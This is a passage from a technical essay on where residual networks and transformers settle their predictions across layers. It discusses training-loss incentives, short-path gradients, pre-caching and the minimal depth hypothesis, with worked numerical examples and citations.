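| No change | No change | Earlier | The states predict the answer sooner, but in a form the unembedding can't read |

The test should also follow tokens for which the model's output stays the same from one checkpoint to the next, and treat newly learned and forgotten tokens separately, so that harder examples learned late don't raise the average settling layer. It should control for word frequency too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that rare tokens converge in later layers than very common ones in all five Pythia models it tested. With a tuned lens, the difference was about 6 to 21% of the network's depth.

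The top token's lead may also grow during training, which by itself could make answers settle in earlier layers. The matching method from *The Convergence Gap* would help control for this.

It would be better to report the full distribution of settling layers than just the average. In the 12-layer model studied in *Darkness Visible*, about 10% of all the correct tokens tested in context, including those the model never predicted, first reached the top rank by the end of the first layer, and another 18% did so in the eighth to tenth layers. A shift in only one of these groups might barely change the average.

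None of this requires training a new language model. The most compute-intensive step would be fitting the tuned lenses, which need little training. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) proposes a similar test for models that run the same layers several times. It found that the repeated passes contributed almost nothing in two undertrained models, and suggests following checkpoints through a longer training run to see whether the model learns to use them.

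## Does the training loss reward finishing early?

The ordinary training loss depends only on the model's final output, so any tendency to settle answers early or late must come from the initial weights, the path gradient descent takes, weight decay or the architecture. In the simplest residual networks, gradient descent and weight decay both spread the computation evenly across the layers.

### Same function, same loss

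If layers 1 to 3 of a six-layer transformer compute its answers and layers 4 to 6 add nothing to the residual stream, moving the last three layers to the bottom, with all weights unchanged, doesn't change the loss. The moved layers leave the stream as it was, so the other three receive the same inputs as before and the model gives the same output for every text. The sum of the squared weights also stays the same, so weight decay doesn't favor either order. But an answer that settled at layer 3 in the original model settles at layer 6 in the reordered one.

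The training loss favours using every layer, unless developers add a term that penalises computation. No model predicts text perfectly, so using an idle layer could almost always lower the loss a little.

### Two layers and one multiplication

Suppose the residual stream is a single number x. The first layer adds a times the stream, and the second adds b times the result, so the output is (1 + a)(1 + b)x. The target is 2x. For x = 1, we can write the loss as

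loss = ½ · e², where e = (1 + a)(1 + b) − 2

and the gradients are

∂loss/∂a = e · (1 + b)  and  ∂loss/∂b = e · (1 + a)

At a = b = 0, both gradients are −1. Gradient descent raises both weights by the same amount, which keeps the gradients equal at the next step too. Training ends when (1 + a)² = 2, with a = b = 0.414. Other solutions fit the target just as well:

| Solution | a | b | Stream after layer 1 | Sum of squared weights | Largest stable step size |
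|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.414 | 0.414 | 1.414 | 0.343 | 0.5 |
| First layer only | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Second layer only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

The shared solution has the smallest sum of squared weights of any exact solution, so weight decay favours it. Large training steps favour it too. With a step size of 0.45, gradient descent would overshoot and move away from either one-layer solution, but it could stay at the shared one. The 2022 survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* describes the same preference for balanced layers in larger linear networks.

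But the starting point matters. If the steps are very small and there is no weight decay, (1 + a)² − (1 + b)² stays constant during training. Starting from a = 0.5 and b = 0, training ends at about 0.65 and 0.21, so the first layer keeps most of its lead. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) derives the matrix version of this rule for two-layer linear networks. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) proves a related rule for the incoming and outgoing weights of each neuron in fully connected networks. So gradient descent alone preserves an existing imbalance between the layers, and weight decay gradually reduces it.

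### Many layers

With n layers, each needs a weight of only 2^(1/n) − 1. For 32 layers that is about 0.022, and the squared weights add up to 0.015, compared with 1 if a single layer does all the doubling. Bartlett, Helmbold and Long (2018) proved a matrix version in *Gradient descent with identity initialization efficiently learns positive definite linear transformations*. They started every layer as the identity, which leaves its input unchanged, and trained the network to stretch or shrink its input by positive factors along fixed perpendicular directions. The layers stayed identical to one another throughout training, and each learned the nth root of every factor.

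Some nonlinear networks behave similarly. Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, trained residual image classifiers and found that each image's internal state moved in roughly equal steps along a straight line. Stronger weight decay strengthened the underlying alignment between layers, and the alignment disappeared without skip connections, which carry the stream past each layer. *A Principle of Least Action for the Training of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that residual networks tend to move their inputs little from layer to layer, and that those that moved them less usually did better on test data.

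Li and Papyan didn't test transformers. *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024) reports that training also straightens the path through the layers in language models, but that the steps grow exponentially with depth. The layers could still be sharing the work evenly. In the scalar example, the stream goes from 1 to 1.414 to 2, so the second step is larger even though both layers multiply by the same factor.

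Weight decay doesn't always spread the work. Jacot and Kaiser (2024), in *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning*, studied "leaky" residual networks, in which every layer loses part of the stream:

h(l+1) = (1 − c) · h(l) + F(h(l))

Here c sets the size of the leak. Layers must use some of their weights to keep information from fading, and they must use more when the information occupies more independent directions. When the leak is large, the solution that minimizes this use of weights compresses the input into a few directions in the first layers, changes it very little in the middle, and produces the output in the last layers.

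Ordinary transformers have no such leak. But Jacot and Kaiser show that a network with no leak and very large outputs is equivalent, apart from bias terms, to a leaky one with smaller outputs. The usual classification loss keeps pushing outputs to be larger, so they suggest the same effect could build up slowly in ordinary residual networks.

### Operations that layers can't share

Layers can easily share the work of doubling a number, but not of reversing its sign. If the target in the two-layer example is −x and training again starts from a = b = 0, the two weights stay equal. The output is then (1 + a)²x, which can't be negative for a positive x, so gradient descent brings it down to 0 and stalls there.

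To reach −x, exactly one layer has to reverse the sign. The solution with the smallest weight-decay penalty has weights of 0.618 and −1.618, and the penalty is the same whichever layer has the negative weight. Weight decay therefore favours concentrating the reversal in one layer, but it doesn't favour an early layer over a late one. With random initial weights, which layer reverses the sign would depend on the starting point.

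Bartlett and colleagues proved that training from the identity fails in the same way for matrices, even with a penalty for moving away from the identity. In some of their cases, the layers could in principle share the work. For example, a half turn of a flat surface reverses both of its axes, and 32 layers could produce it by each turning the surface 5.6 degrees. But gradient descent starting from the identity treats each axis separately and never reaches the rotation. So training may not reach an evenly shared solution even when one exists.

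### Results that later layers need

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model that works step by step must identify John Lennon before it can look up Yoko Ono. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so identifying Lennon early leaves more layers for looking up Ono.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied such questions in six Llama and Pythia models. They inserted internal states into a separate prompt that made the model describe the person or thing each state represented. For questions that the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B got right, the intermediate answer first appeared at layer 7.7 on average and the final answer at layer 16.9.

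They also looked at questions the model got wrong even though it knew both facts. Moving a state from a later layer to an earlier one, which gives the model more layers to work with, could correct up to 66% of these errors. That figure is an upper bound because it counts a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked. The evidence that a late first step causes the errors is mixed, since the intermediate answer appeared later in the wrong cases in four of the six models but slightly earlier in the other two. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) suggests instead that the moved state simply makes the model more likely to recall the final answer.

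Training can place facts in early layers even when those facts don't need to be there. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts and on two-step questions that used only some of them. The model resolved single facts by about layer 5, and the layers above mostly converted the result into an output. It eventually learned to answer new two-step questions whose first step was a fact that no two-step training question had used. It managed this for only some of those facts, but their answers must have been available early enough for the second step. Nothing in the training data required those answers to be available early. The model probably used the same early layers for all facts. If so, a need for early answers to some facts can also affect where the model resolves others.

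The model consistently failed when one of the remaining facts came second, because the upper layers had never learned to look up that fact. Sharing weights between the top four layers and the bottom four let the model answer these questions too.

This pressure toward early layers applies to intermediate results, not final answers. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) tested chains of up to four steps and found that shallower layers handled the earlier steps and deeper layers the later ones. The final answer therefore has to come in a later layer when the chain is longer.

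### Results that later tokens need

The model can also use a result when processing later tokens, but only in layers above the one that produced it. If a 32-layer model identifies a paragraph as being about France in layer 30, only layers 31 and 32 can use this result for later tokens. If it does so in layer 10, 22 layers can use it.

The training loss does reward this kind of preparation, because it adds up the losses at all positions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate the gradient by position. If ℓ(j) is the loss at position j and θ(i) stands for the weights as the model uses them at position i, the training signal for position i is

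Σ ∂ℓ(j)/∂θ(i), summed over every j ≥ i

The term with j = i rewards a better prediction of the next token. The others reward computing something at position i that helps at later positions, which Wu and colleagues call "pre-caching". Features that help predict the next token may also happen to be useful later, which they call "breadcrumbs". To tell the two apart, they trained "myopic" models without the terms for later positions.

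One of their tasks required the model to prepare for later predictions. Each input was a random number x, and the target was sometimes the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. An ordinary two-layer transformer computed sin(10x) for the current number in its first layer, although the current prediction didn't need it. Later tokens couldn't have read the result from the second layer. In one version of the task, the ordinary model's loss was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

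The effect was much smaller in ordinary text. With a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the losses were as follows:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowered the loss by 2.05, and myopic training reduced this benefit by only 0.12. In tests on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more in larger models.

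*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) reports a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, where the loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without it. Attention reads earlier tokens through two sets of weights, called keys and values. Wu and colleagues let these weights learn from later predictions, but Rofin and colleagues did not, which may partly explain the larger gap.

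Rofin and colleagues also trained a model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It represented squares that affected the next move better than squares that didn't, and the difference grew with depth. This suggests that early layers keep more information for later use, while late layers concentrate on the immediate prediction.

Pretrained models also seem to have most of what later tokens need by the middle layers. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, froze the states of all earlier tokens partway up three 32-layer models, so that the current token could attend only to those frozen states in the layers above. The models named the capitals of countries about as well as usual even with the top half frozen. The researchers also replaced the state for "Italy" with that for "France". The models answered "Paris" if the swap came in roughly the first two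 thirds of the layers and "Rome" if it came later. But on questions about a passage, Mistral-7B needed updated states until layer 30, and on simple sums, a maths-trained model scored at chance level when the researchers removed attention from the upper layers.

None of these experiments measured where predictions settle, and I doubt that reuse by later tokens puts much pressure on the next-token prediction to settle early. Once "Paris" is in the text, it becomes the next input, and later tokens can attend to it from the first layer onward. Having the prediction available in the previous token's state as well adds little. Information that isn't written in the text, such as the topic of a paragraph or the structure of a program, is more useful to later tokens.

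### Reasons to finish late

A prediction that settles later can use more information from the context. After layer l, a token's state can include information from earlier tokens only if their states contained it by layer l − 1. If an important clue becomes available at layer 20, a prediction that settled at layer 10 can't have used it.

The loss also rewards better probabilities after the right token is already ranked first. A model is calibrated if, for example, tokens it gives a 70% probability are correct about 70% of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) links calibration to the usual pretraining loss, and predicts that calibration can break down under reinforcement learning. Late layers are a natural place to adjust the probabilities, because any later change to the scores could undo the adjustment. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that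 training a model to state its confidence more accurately mainly changed how late layers turned an existing internal signal into words. This supports the idea only indirectly, because a model's stated confidence is different from its token probabilities.

If such an adjustment doesn't change the top-ranked token, it delays settling only under criteria that compare whole distributions, such as KL divergence.

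## Does backpropagation favour short paths through the network?

In residual networks, much of the gradient reaches the weights along paths that pass through only a few layers, especially early in training. But those few layers can be late or early ones, so a preference for short paths would not by itself make predictions settle in early layers.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) introduced the idea in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, a study of image classifiers built from residual blocks. Each block adds its output to a running state, as a transformer layer does.

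### Paths through a residual network

Write y0 for the input and f1, f2 and f3 for what three blocks compute. The output is then

y3 = y0 + f1(y0) + f2(y0 + f1(y0)) + f3(y0 + f1(y0) + f2(y0 + f1(y0)))

With three blocks, a signal can go through or skip each one, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. One path skips every block, three go through one block, three go through two, and one goes through all three. With n blocks there are 2^n paths, and C(n,k) of them go through exactly k blocks, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from n. The path lengths therefore follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n coin tosses. In a network with 54 blocks, the average path goes through 27, and more than 95% of paths go through 19 to 35.

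Backpropagation is the procedure that works backwards from the loss to find the gradient for every weight. If J1, J2 and J3 are the matrices of derivatives of the three blocks, and I is the identity matrix, which stands for skipping a block, then

∂y3/∂y0 = (I + J3)(I + J2)(I + J1)
= I + J1 + J2 + J3 + J2J1 + J3J1 + J3J2 + J3J2J1

Each of the eight terms is the gradient along one path, and together they give the exact total.

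The output, unlike the gradient, is generally not the sum of the separate paths. For example, with an input of 1 and two residual blocks, f1(x) = x and f2(x) = x², the first block turns the state into 2 and the second adds 4, so the output is 6. Running the four paths separately and adding the results gives only 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, because (1 + 1)² is more than 1² + 1². The path gradients from the full forward pass do add up to the total gradient, 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10.

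Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, derive a series for the output that makes up the difference. Its terms for pairs of blocks measure how much the later block's output changes when the earlier block shifts its input slightly, rather than feeding the earlier block's output into the later block. In the example, the pair term is 2 instead of 1, which brings the total to 5, and a higher-order term adds the remaining 1.

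### Deleting and shuffling blocks

Veit and colleagues trained a 110-layer classifier with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, then removed parts of it without retraining. Deleting a single block made no noticeable difference, except for the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. In a 15-layer VGG network, which has no skip connections and so only one path, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance.

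Deleting more blocks raised the error smoothly. Ten deletions leave 2^44 of the 2^54 paths, or about one in a thousand (the paper gives one in a million, which would take twenty deletions). The error at that point was around 20%, compared with about 6% for an intact network. Swapping pairs of blocks also raised the error gradually as the order became more scrambled.

One would expect a smooth decline from an ensemble, a group of models that vote or average their predictions. Deletions also remove long paths much faster than short ones. In a network of n blocks, the share of paths of length k that survive d deletions is C(n−d,k) / C(n,k). Deleting ten of 54 blocks leaves 34% of the 5-block paths, but only 8% of the 11-block paths and 0.04% of the 27-block paths.

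But a network could produce these results without being an ensemble. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) propose instead, in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, that successive layers refine their estimates of the same features. A network that made 54 small corrections in sequence could also lose a few of them without much harm.

### How much gradient each path carries

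To measure the gradient along single paths, Veit and colleagues ran a batch of images through the whole trained network, then chose k blocks at random. In the backward pass, they sent the gradient through the layers inside those blocks and through the skip connections of all the others. They recorded the gradient's size at the input, taking 1,000 measurements for each k. The size fell roughly exponentially as k increased.

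They then multiplied the average size at each length by the number of paths of that length. Almost all of the total came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. Each block contains two layers, so these paths are 10 to 34 layers long in a 110-layer network.

A simple calculation gives nearly the same range. Suppose that each block passes on a quarter of the gradient (an illustrative value, not one from the paper). The contribution of paths of length k is then proportional to

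C(54,k) × 0.25^k

| Blocks on the path | Number of paths | Gradient per path | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 0.25 | 0.008% |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 0.00098 | 1.8% |
| 11 | 96 billion | 0.00000024 | 13.3% |
| 17 | 47 trillion | 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.6% |
| 27 | 1.9 quadrillion | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.00006% |

The gradient per path is largest for very short paths, which are few, and almost zero for paths of average length, which are extremely common. The total gradient carried by all paths of a given length peaks at 10 and 11 blocks, and lengths from 5 to 17 account for about 97.5% of the gradient.

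Veit and colleagues also trained a new network on short paths only. For each batch they used 23 of the 54 blocks, chosen at random, so that the average path went through 11.5 blocks. This network had an error of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for one trained in full. The difference was not statistically significant. They conclude that training doesn't need the long paths.

The test has two weaknesses. Every batch still went through 23 blocks in sequence, or 46 layers. Dropping random blocks during training tends to improve accuracy by itself, as Abdi and Nahavandi (2016) point out in *Multi-Residual Networks*, and this improvement could have hidden some harm from losing the long paths.

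Abdi and Nahavandi offer separate evidence that the task needs little depth. They built a 14-layer network with ten functions side by side in each block, and gave it as many parameters as a 110-layer residual network. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 6.42%, compared with 6.37% and 6.61% for two versions of the 110-layer network. With only 8 layers, the error rose to 7.37%. However, a deep network might still learn a deep solution to a task that a shallow network can do.

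### Where the preference comes from

Backpropagation applies the same rule to every path, so any preference for short paths must come from the blocks. De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Deep Residual Networks Towards Shallow Paths*, attribute this preference to normalisation. Without normalisation, each block's output has about the same variance as its input at initialisation. All paths then contribute equally, and most of them go through about half of the blocks.

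With normalisation inside the blocks, each block's output has a variance of about 1, however large the state is. The state's variance therefore grows by about 1 at every block and is about i just before block i. A signal that goes through block i has its variance divided by i, while a signal that skips the block keeps its full variance. In a simulated, untrained network of 10,000 blocks, 97% of the output's variance came from paths through 15 blocks or fewer. By the same rule, paths in a 54-block network go through about 4 blocks on average, when each path is weighted by its share of the output's variance.

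De and Smith note that this argument also covers pre-norm transformers. It doesn't cover the original transformer design, which normalised the residual stream itself.

The preference seems to weaken as training proceeds. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, give the paths of length r in a network of depth p a weight proportional to

C(p−1, r−1) · β^r

where β grows with the scale of the weights. In very deep networks the weight peaks at a fraction β/(1+β) of the depth. For β = 0.25 that is one fifth, or about 11 of 54 blocks, as in the calculation above. If training raised β to 1, the peak would move to half the depth. Littwin and Wolf argue that training does raise it, because once the short paths have learned what they can, the gradient from longer paths pushes the scale up. Their theory treats neurons as switching on and off at random, and their experiment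 on these scales used a ten-layer network and artificial data.

Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Accelerated Training through Iterative Gradient Propagation Along the Residual Path*. They split the exact gradient by the number of blocks it crosses and tracked each part during training. The contributions shifted slowly toward longer paths, with the smallest shift in the transformer. If short paths were a sign of shallow computation, this shift would mean that computation became less shallow during training.

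### Path gradients can cancel

Veit and colleagues multiplied the number of paths by the average size of their gradients, which treats the gradients as if they pointed in the same direction. In the quarter-per-block example, the gradient would then grow by a factor of 1.25^54, or about 170,000, on its way to the input. If the path gradients were instead at right angles to one another, their squares would add, and paths through k blocks would contribute to the squared total in proportion to C(54,k) × 0.25^(2k). This contribution peaks at 3 blocks instead of 11, and the total gradient grows only about fivefold. So the range of 5 to 17 blocks depends heavily on the assumption that the gradients point the same way, which the experiment did not test.

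Fagnou and colleagues avoid this problem by adding up the actual gradients. They ran every forward pass in full, but in the backward pass they kept only the paths through at most k blocks. A 110-layer ResNet trained this way matched ordinary training with k = 4, which is below the range that Veit and colleagues reported. With k = 0, each block receives the gradient from the top of the network only through the skip connections, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 still reached 85%.

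The same method at first caused training to diverge on a small 12-layer GPT-2. Fagnou and colleagues believe this happened because the layers learn to cancel part of the residual stream. They fixed it by counting 0.8x as the skip connection and the layer's usual output plus 0.2x as the block. This changes neither what the model computes nor its full gradient.

To see why this matters, take two layers that each halve a single number. The gradient through both is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

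| How each layer is split | Crossing no block | Crossing one block | Crossing both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and −0.5x | 1 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8x and −0.3x | 0.64 | −0.48 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

If we keep only the paths that cross at most one block, the gradient is 0 under the usual split and 0.16 under the other. How much of the gradient comes from short paths therefore depends partly on which split we choose. This is a serious problem when analysing transformers, whose layers do seem to erase some of what is in the residual stream.

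### Is it really an ensemble?

Each member of an ordinary ensemble has its own weights, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. In a 54-block network, all 2^54 paths share the same 54 blocks, so a change to any block alters half of the paths. Littwin and Wolf also make this point and say that the network is not a real ensemble.

Short paths also depend on the blocks they skip. In the earlier example with f2(x) = x², the path that uses only the second block has a gradient of 4. Without the first block, the second would have received 1 instead of 2, and the path's gradient would have been 2. A gradient that passes back through only one block can therefore depend on a long forward computation. Kim and Lim also find that layers in language models become more dependent on one another during pretraining, which is another reason not to treat layers as if each contributed separately to the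 output.

*Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017) develops the rival view that blocks refine a shared estimate. For a small update F(h) to the state h,

loss(h + F(h)) ≈ loss(h) + F(h) · ∂loss/∂h

so training encourages each block to move the state in a direction that lowers the loss. This applies equally to blocks at any depth.

### Short paths in transformers

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) worked out the paths through networks of attention layers in *Attention is not all you need*. At each layer, a path either goes through one of the H heads or skips the layer, so a network with L layers has C(L,k) × H^k paths that go through exactly k layers. With 12 layers and 12 heads, the average path goes through about 11 layers. By number alone, long paths dominate far more in these networks than in the image classifiers.

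But predictions from the long paths were poor. Dong and colleagues trained six-layer models to memorise labels, sort letters and find the outer points of a cluster, then computed predictions using only random samples of paths of the same length. Predictions from paths through a single layer were more than 80%, 60% and 65% accurate on the three tasks, respectively, while those from the longest paths were little better than guessing. They also prove that repeated attention without skip connections makes the states of all tokens nearly identical, which would explain why the long paths did so poorly.

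This evidence about short paths comes only from small models, and the path formula leaves out the MLPs. A long path could also usefully correct the total even if it can't predict anything by itself.

For larger language models, the best evidence for an ensemble comes from how the loss depends on depth. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, fitted about 200 results from the Chinchilla models with the formula

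loss = a/m^α + b/ℓ^β + c/D^γ + constant

where m is the width, ℓ is the number of layers and D is the amount of training data (β here is just an exponent). They found β = 1.2 ± 0.3, so the part of the loss that depends on depth falls roughly in half when the number of layers doubles. Averaging would produce this pattern. If each layer's contribution has an independent error with variance v, the average over ℓ layers has an error variance of v/ℓ.

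A network that approximates a smooth process in many small steps can produce the same pattern. Liu and colleagues call averaging the probable explanation because successive updates in the Pythia models point in largely unrelated directions, whereas in a smooth process they would be similar. They also found support for averaging in small residual networks without attention.

Their measurements also show that a model can resemble an ensemble without finishing early. They measured how far each layer of Pythia-410M turned the residual stream. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers turned it by similar amounts. For the other 0.4%, mostly the first tokens of documents, the stream stopped turning early. The top prediction can settle while the stream is still turning, so these measurements don't show which layer it settles in, but they give no sign that the computation for most tokens finishes partway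 through the network.

### Short does not mean early

In the earlier six-layer example, moving the idle layers from the top to the bottom made answers settle later, but the paths that produce those answers stayed the same length.

Most short paths are spread over the whole network. If we pick an 11-block path at random from a 54-block network, its last block is, on average, about the 50th. Only about one in 7,300 of these paths stays within the first 27 blocks, and the same number stay within the last 27. Veit and colleagues chose the blocks at random for each length and averaged the results, so we can't tell from their measurements whether the gradient favoured early blocks over late ones.

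Late blocks also have the shortest paths to the loss. The gradient for the last block's weights doesn't pass through any other block. The gradient for the first block's weights can take 2^53 paths through the 53 blocks above it, and only one of these skips them all. So a preference for short paths doesn't disadvantage late blocks in training.

Even a perfect ensemble of single-block paths can settle late. Suppose each of six blocks adds 0.9 points to the correct token's score, whatever the other blocks do. The correct token takes the lead at block 3 if a wrong token starts 2 points ahead, but only at block 6 if the wrong token starts 5 points ahead. The paths are equally short in both cases, and the settling layer depends on the wrong token's initial lead.

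Normalisation gives early blocks more influence in an untrained network. Csordás and colleagues note that later layers have more difficulty changing the direction of a residual stream that has already grown large. But this effect depends on a block's position in the network, so it also weakens short paths that run through late blocks.

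## Do deep classifiers learn to use fewer layers than they have?

Some image classifiers finish sorting their training images into classes well before the last layer, and adding more layers hardly changes the depth at which this happens. This suggests that training can leave the later layers contributing little. But the evidence comes from small networks without skip connections, trained to near-perfect accuracy on ten classes, and the most likely explanation doesn't apply to a transformer trained on text.

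### Nearest-class-centre separability

The measure comes from research on neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. If a classifier keeps training after it gets every training picture right, pictures of the same class end up with almost the same state just before the final layer. The class averages also spread out at equal angles from one another. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks* (Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul, 2022) looks for a weaker form of this pattern in earlier layers.

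At each layer l, they averaged the states of all the training pictures in class c to find the class's centre, μ(l, c). They then assigned each picture to the class with the nearest centre:

guess(l) = the class c with the smallest ‖h(l) − μ(l, c)‖

A layer is nearest-class-centre separable if guessing the class whose centre is nearest in that layer gives the right answer for every training picture. The ε-effective depth is the first layer where the share of wrong guesses is at most ε, or the total number of layers if none qualifies.

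Suppose a layer represents each picture by one number, with three cats at 1, 2 and 9 and three dogs at 6, 7 and 8. The centres are 4 and 7, so the rule misclassifies the cat at 9 as a dog and gets one picture in six wrong. If the next layer moves that cat to 3, all six are right. The effective depth is therefore the first layer with ε = 0.2 and the second with ε = 0.01.

Unlike prediction depth, this measure gives one number for the whole training set and compares guesses with the correct labels instead of with the network's final answers. The second difference disappears once the network gets every training picture right.

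### The same layer at every depth

Galanti and colleagues propose the minimal depth hypothesis for plain convolutional networks and MLPs trained with weight decay and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small random batches of examples. The hypothesis is that each dataset has a number L₀ such that any network with at least L₀ layers becomes approximately separable by layer L₀ and stays separable in every layer above.

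They tested it on CIFAR10, Fashion MNIST and MNIST (handwritten digits), training each network for 500 passes over the data. The rule correctly classified nearly 100% of the CIFAR10 training pictures from the eighth layer on, in every convolutional network with at least eight hidden layers of 400 channels. The paper describes these networks as having an effective depth of 7, so its layer counts may be off by one. For any ε, networks of different depths had almost the same effective depth, averaged over five random starting points.

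The extra layers barely affected accuracy either. With 100 channels per layer, test error on CIFAR10 was 26.6% with 16 layers and 26.5% with 18 or 20.

Effective depth rose when the researchers gave some training pictures random labels. In ten-layer networks, the results were:

| Dataset | Channels | Random labels | ε | Effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 400 | None | 0.02 | 5 |
| CIFAR10 | 400 | 10% or 25% | 0.02 | 6 |
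| MNIST | 50 | None | 0.01 | 5 |
| MNIST | 50 | 2% | 0.01 | 10 |

Part of this rise follows from the definition. If 2% of the digits have random labels, a layer that sorts every digit by its true class will disagree with almost 2% of the labels, which is above the 1% threshold. So the network can't reach its effective depth until it has also separated the random labels it memorised. In the narrow MNIST network this took all ten layers, but in the wide CIFAR10 network it took only one more layer than before.

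Galanti and colleagues used this difference to estimate how often a network will mislabel new pictures. When a network mislabels a share of new pictures, its answers amount to a partly random labelling that it can fit at its own effective depth. A network whose effective depth is smaller than that of any network that could fit 10% random labels should therefore mislabel no more than about 10% of new pictures. Their estimated upper limits on the error were 10% for MNIST and 66% for CIFAR10, while the measured errors were about 0.8% and 27%. These limits are loose, but the older theoretical limits they compared them with were in the thousands or higher.

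### Minimal depth may not be minimal

The evidence for the hypothesis is weaker than its name suggests. Galanti and colleagues caution that the depth SGD finds is not necessarily the lowest at which the classes could be separated. If five layers were enough for a task but SGD always used eight, networks with 10, 15 and 20 layers would all have the same effective depth. Finding the true minimum is computationally hard, so they estimated it by training shallower networks several times and keeping the best result.

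Layers above the effective depth may still make the classes more tightly clustered. For example, if the states of two classes form circles of radius 1 with centres four units apart, the nearest-centre rule already classifies every point correctly. If later layers shrink both circles to a radius of 0.1, the clusters become much tighter, but the effective depth doesn't change. In the experiments, clustering became tighter as the networks got deeper.

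### From low rank to low depth

One possible explanation is that training favours weight matrices of low rank. A matrix's rank is the number of independent input directions it passes on.

Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, traced this bias to SGD and weight decay. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example has a rank of at most 1, so the gradient from a batch of B examples has a rank of at most B. Each step shrinks the existing weights slightly and adds one of these gradients. After n steps, the weights are

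W(T) = (1 − 2μλ)ⁿ · W(T−n) + a matrix of rank at most B·n

where μ is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. The first term fades, leaving mostly recent updates. To within a relative error of ε, the rank is then at most

r = B · log(2/ε) / (2μλ)

This limit doesn't grow with the size of the network, but it can be far too high to be useful. With ε = 0.01 and the batch size, weight decay and initial learning rate from the depth experiments, the limit is about 7 million, but a matrix with 400 rows can't have a rank above 400.

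The experiments are better evidence. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR10, smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay all lowered the average rank. The published version of this work, *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks* (Galanti, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), calls weight decay essential to the bias toward low rank but describes the effect on test performance as "noticeable, yet marginal".

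Depth lowers rank even without training. Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, drew 4,096 random sets of weights for networks with 1 to 16 layers. They measured how evenly the final states were spread over different directions, using

effective rank = −Σ s(i) · log s(i)

where s(i) is each direction's share of the total strength. Deeper networks had lower effective ranks. Multiplying matrices produces this effect. If every layer keeps one direction at full strength and another at 0.8, then after 16 layers the second has a strength of only 0.8¹⁶, or 0.03. The effective rank falls from 0.69 after one layer to 0.13.

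Deeper networks still had lower effective ranks after training, even with optimisers that use no gradients. Huh and colleagues conjecture that low-rank states make up a larger share of the possible weight settings in deeper networks. They don't claim that the network's function is simpler, and their result doesn't imply that the network uses fewer layers.

One could argue from low rank to low depth by counting the weight needed to pass information along. In a network without skip connections, a layer with nothing to compute must still pass on its input, which takes about one unit of squared weight per direction. Suppose three layers only pass information on, and the unsorted pictures occupy 100 directions. These layers would need about 300 units if they came before the sorting, but about 27 if they came after it, because nine directions are enough to keep ten classes at equal angles. Weight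 decay penalises squared weight, so it would favour sorting the pictures early.

Galanti and colleagues, in their work on rank, summarise an earlier theorem that supports part of this argument. The theorem is about the L-layer network that fits the data with the smallest weights. If a network with only L′ layers could separate the data, the top L − L′ layers of the L-layer network have rank at most 2. But gradient descent may not find this network.

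Low rank also doesn't guarantee that the classes are separable. Suppose a layer reduces every picture to a number between 0 and 10, with cats between 4 and 6 and dogs spread evenly on both sides. The layer's output has rank 1, but both class centres are 5, so the nearest-centre rule fails and later layers still have to separate the classes. Jacot and Kaiser's leaky networks compress their input early but produce the output in the last layers. The depth experiments used only one weight-decay setting. A proper test would vary the weight decay and measure rank and effective depth in the same networks.

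### What skip connections change

The argument from weight decay fails for residual networks, because the skip connection passes everything on without using any weights. Weight decay then gives no reason to expect early sorting, and it can favour spreading the computation over many layers, as in the earlier doubling example.

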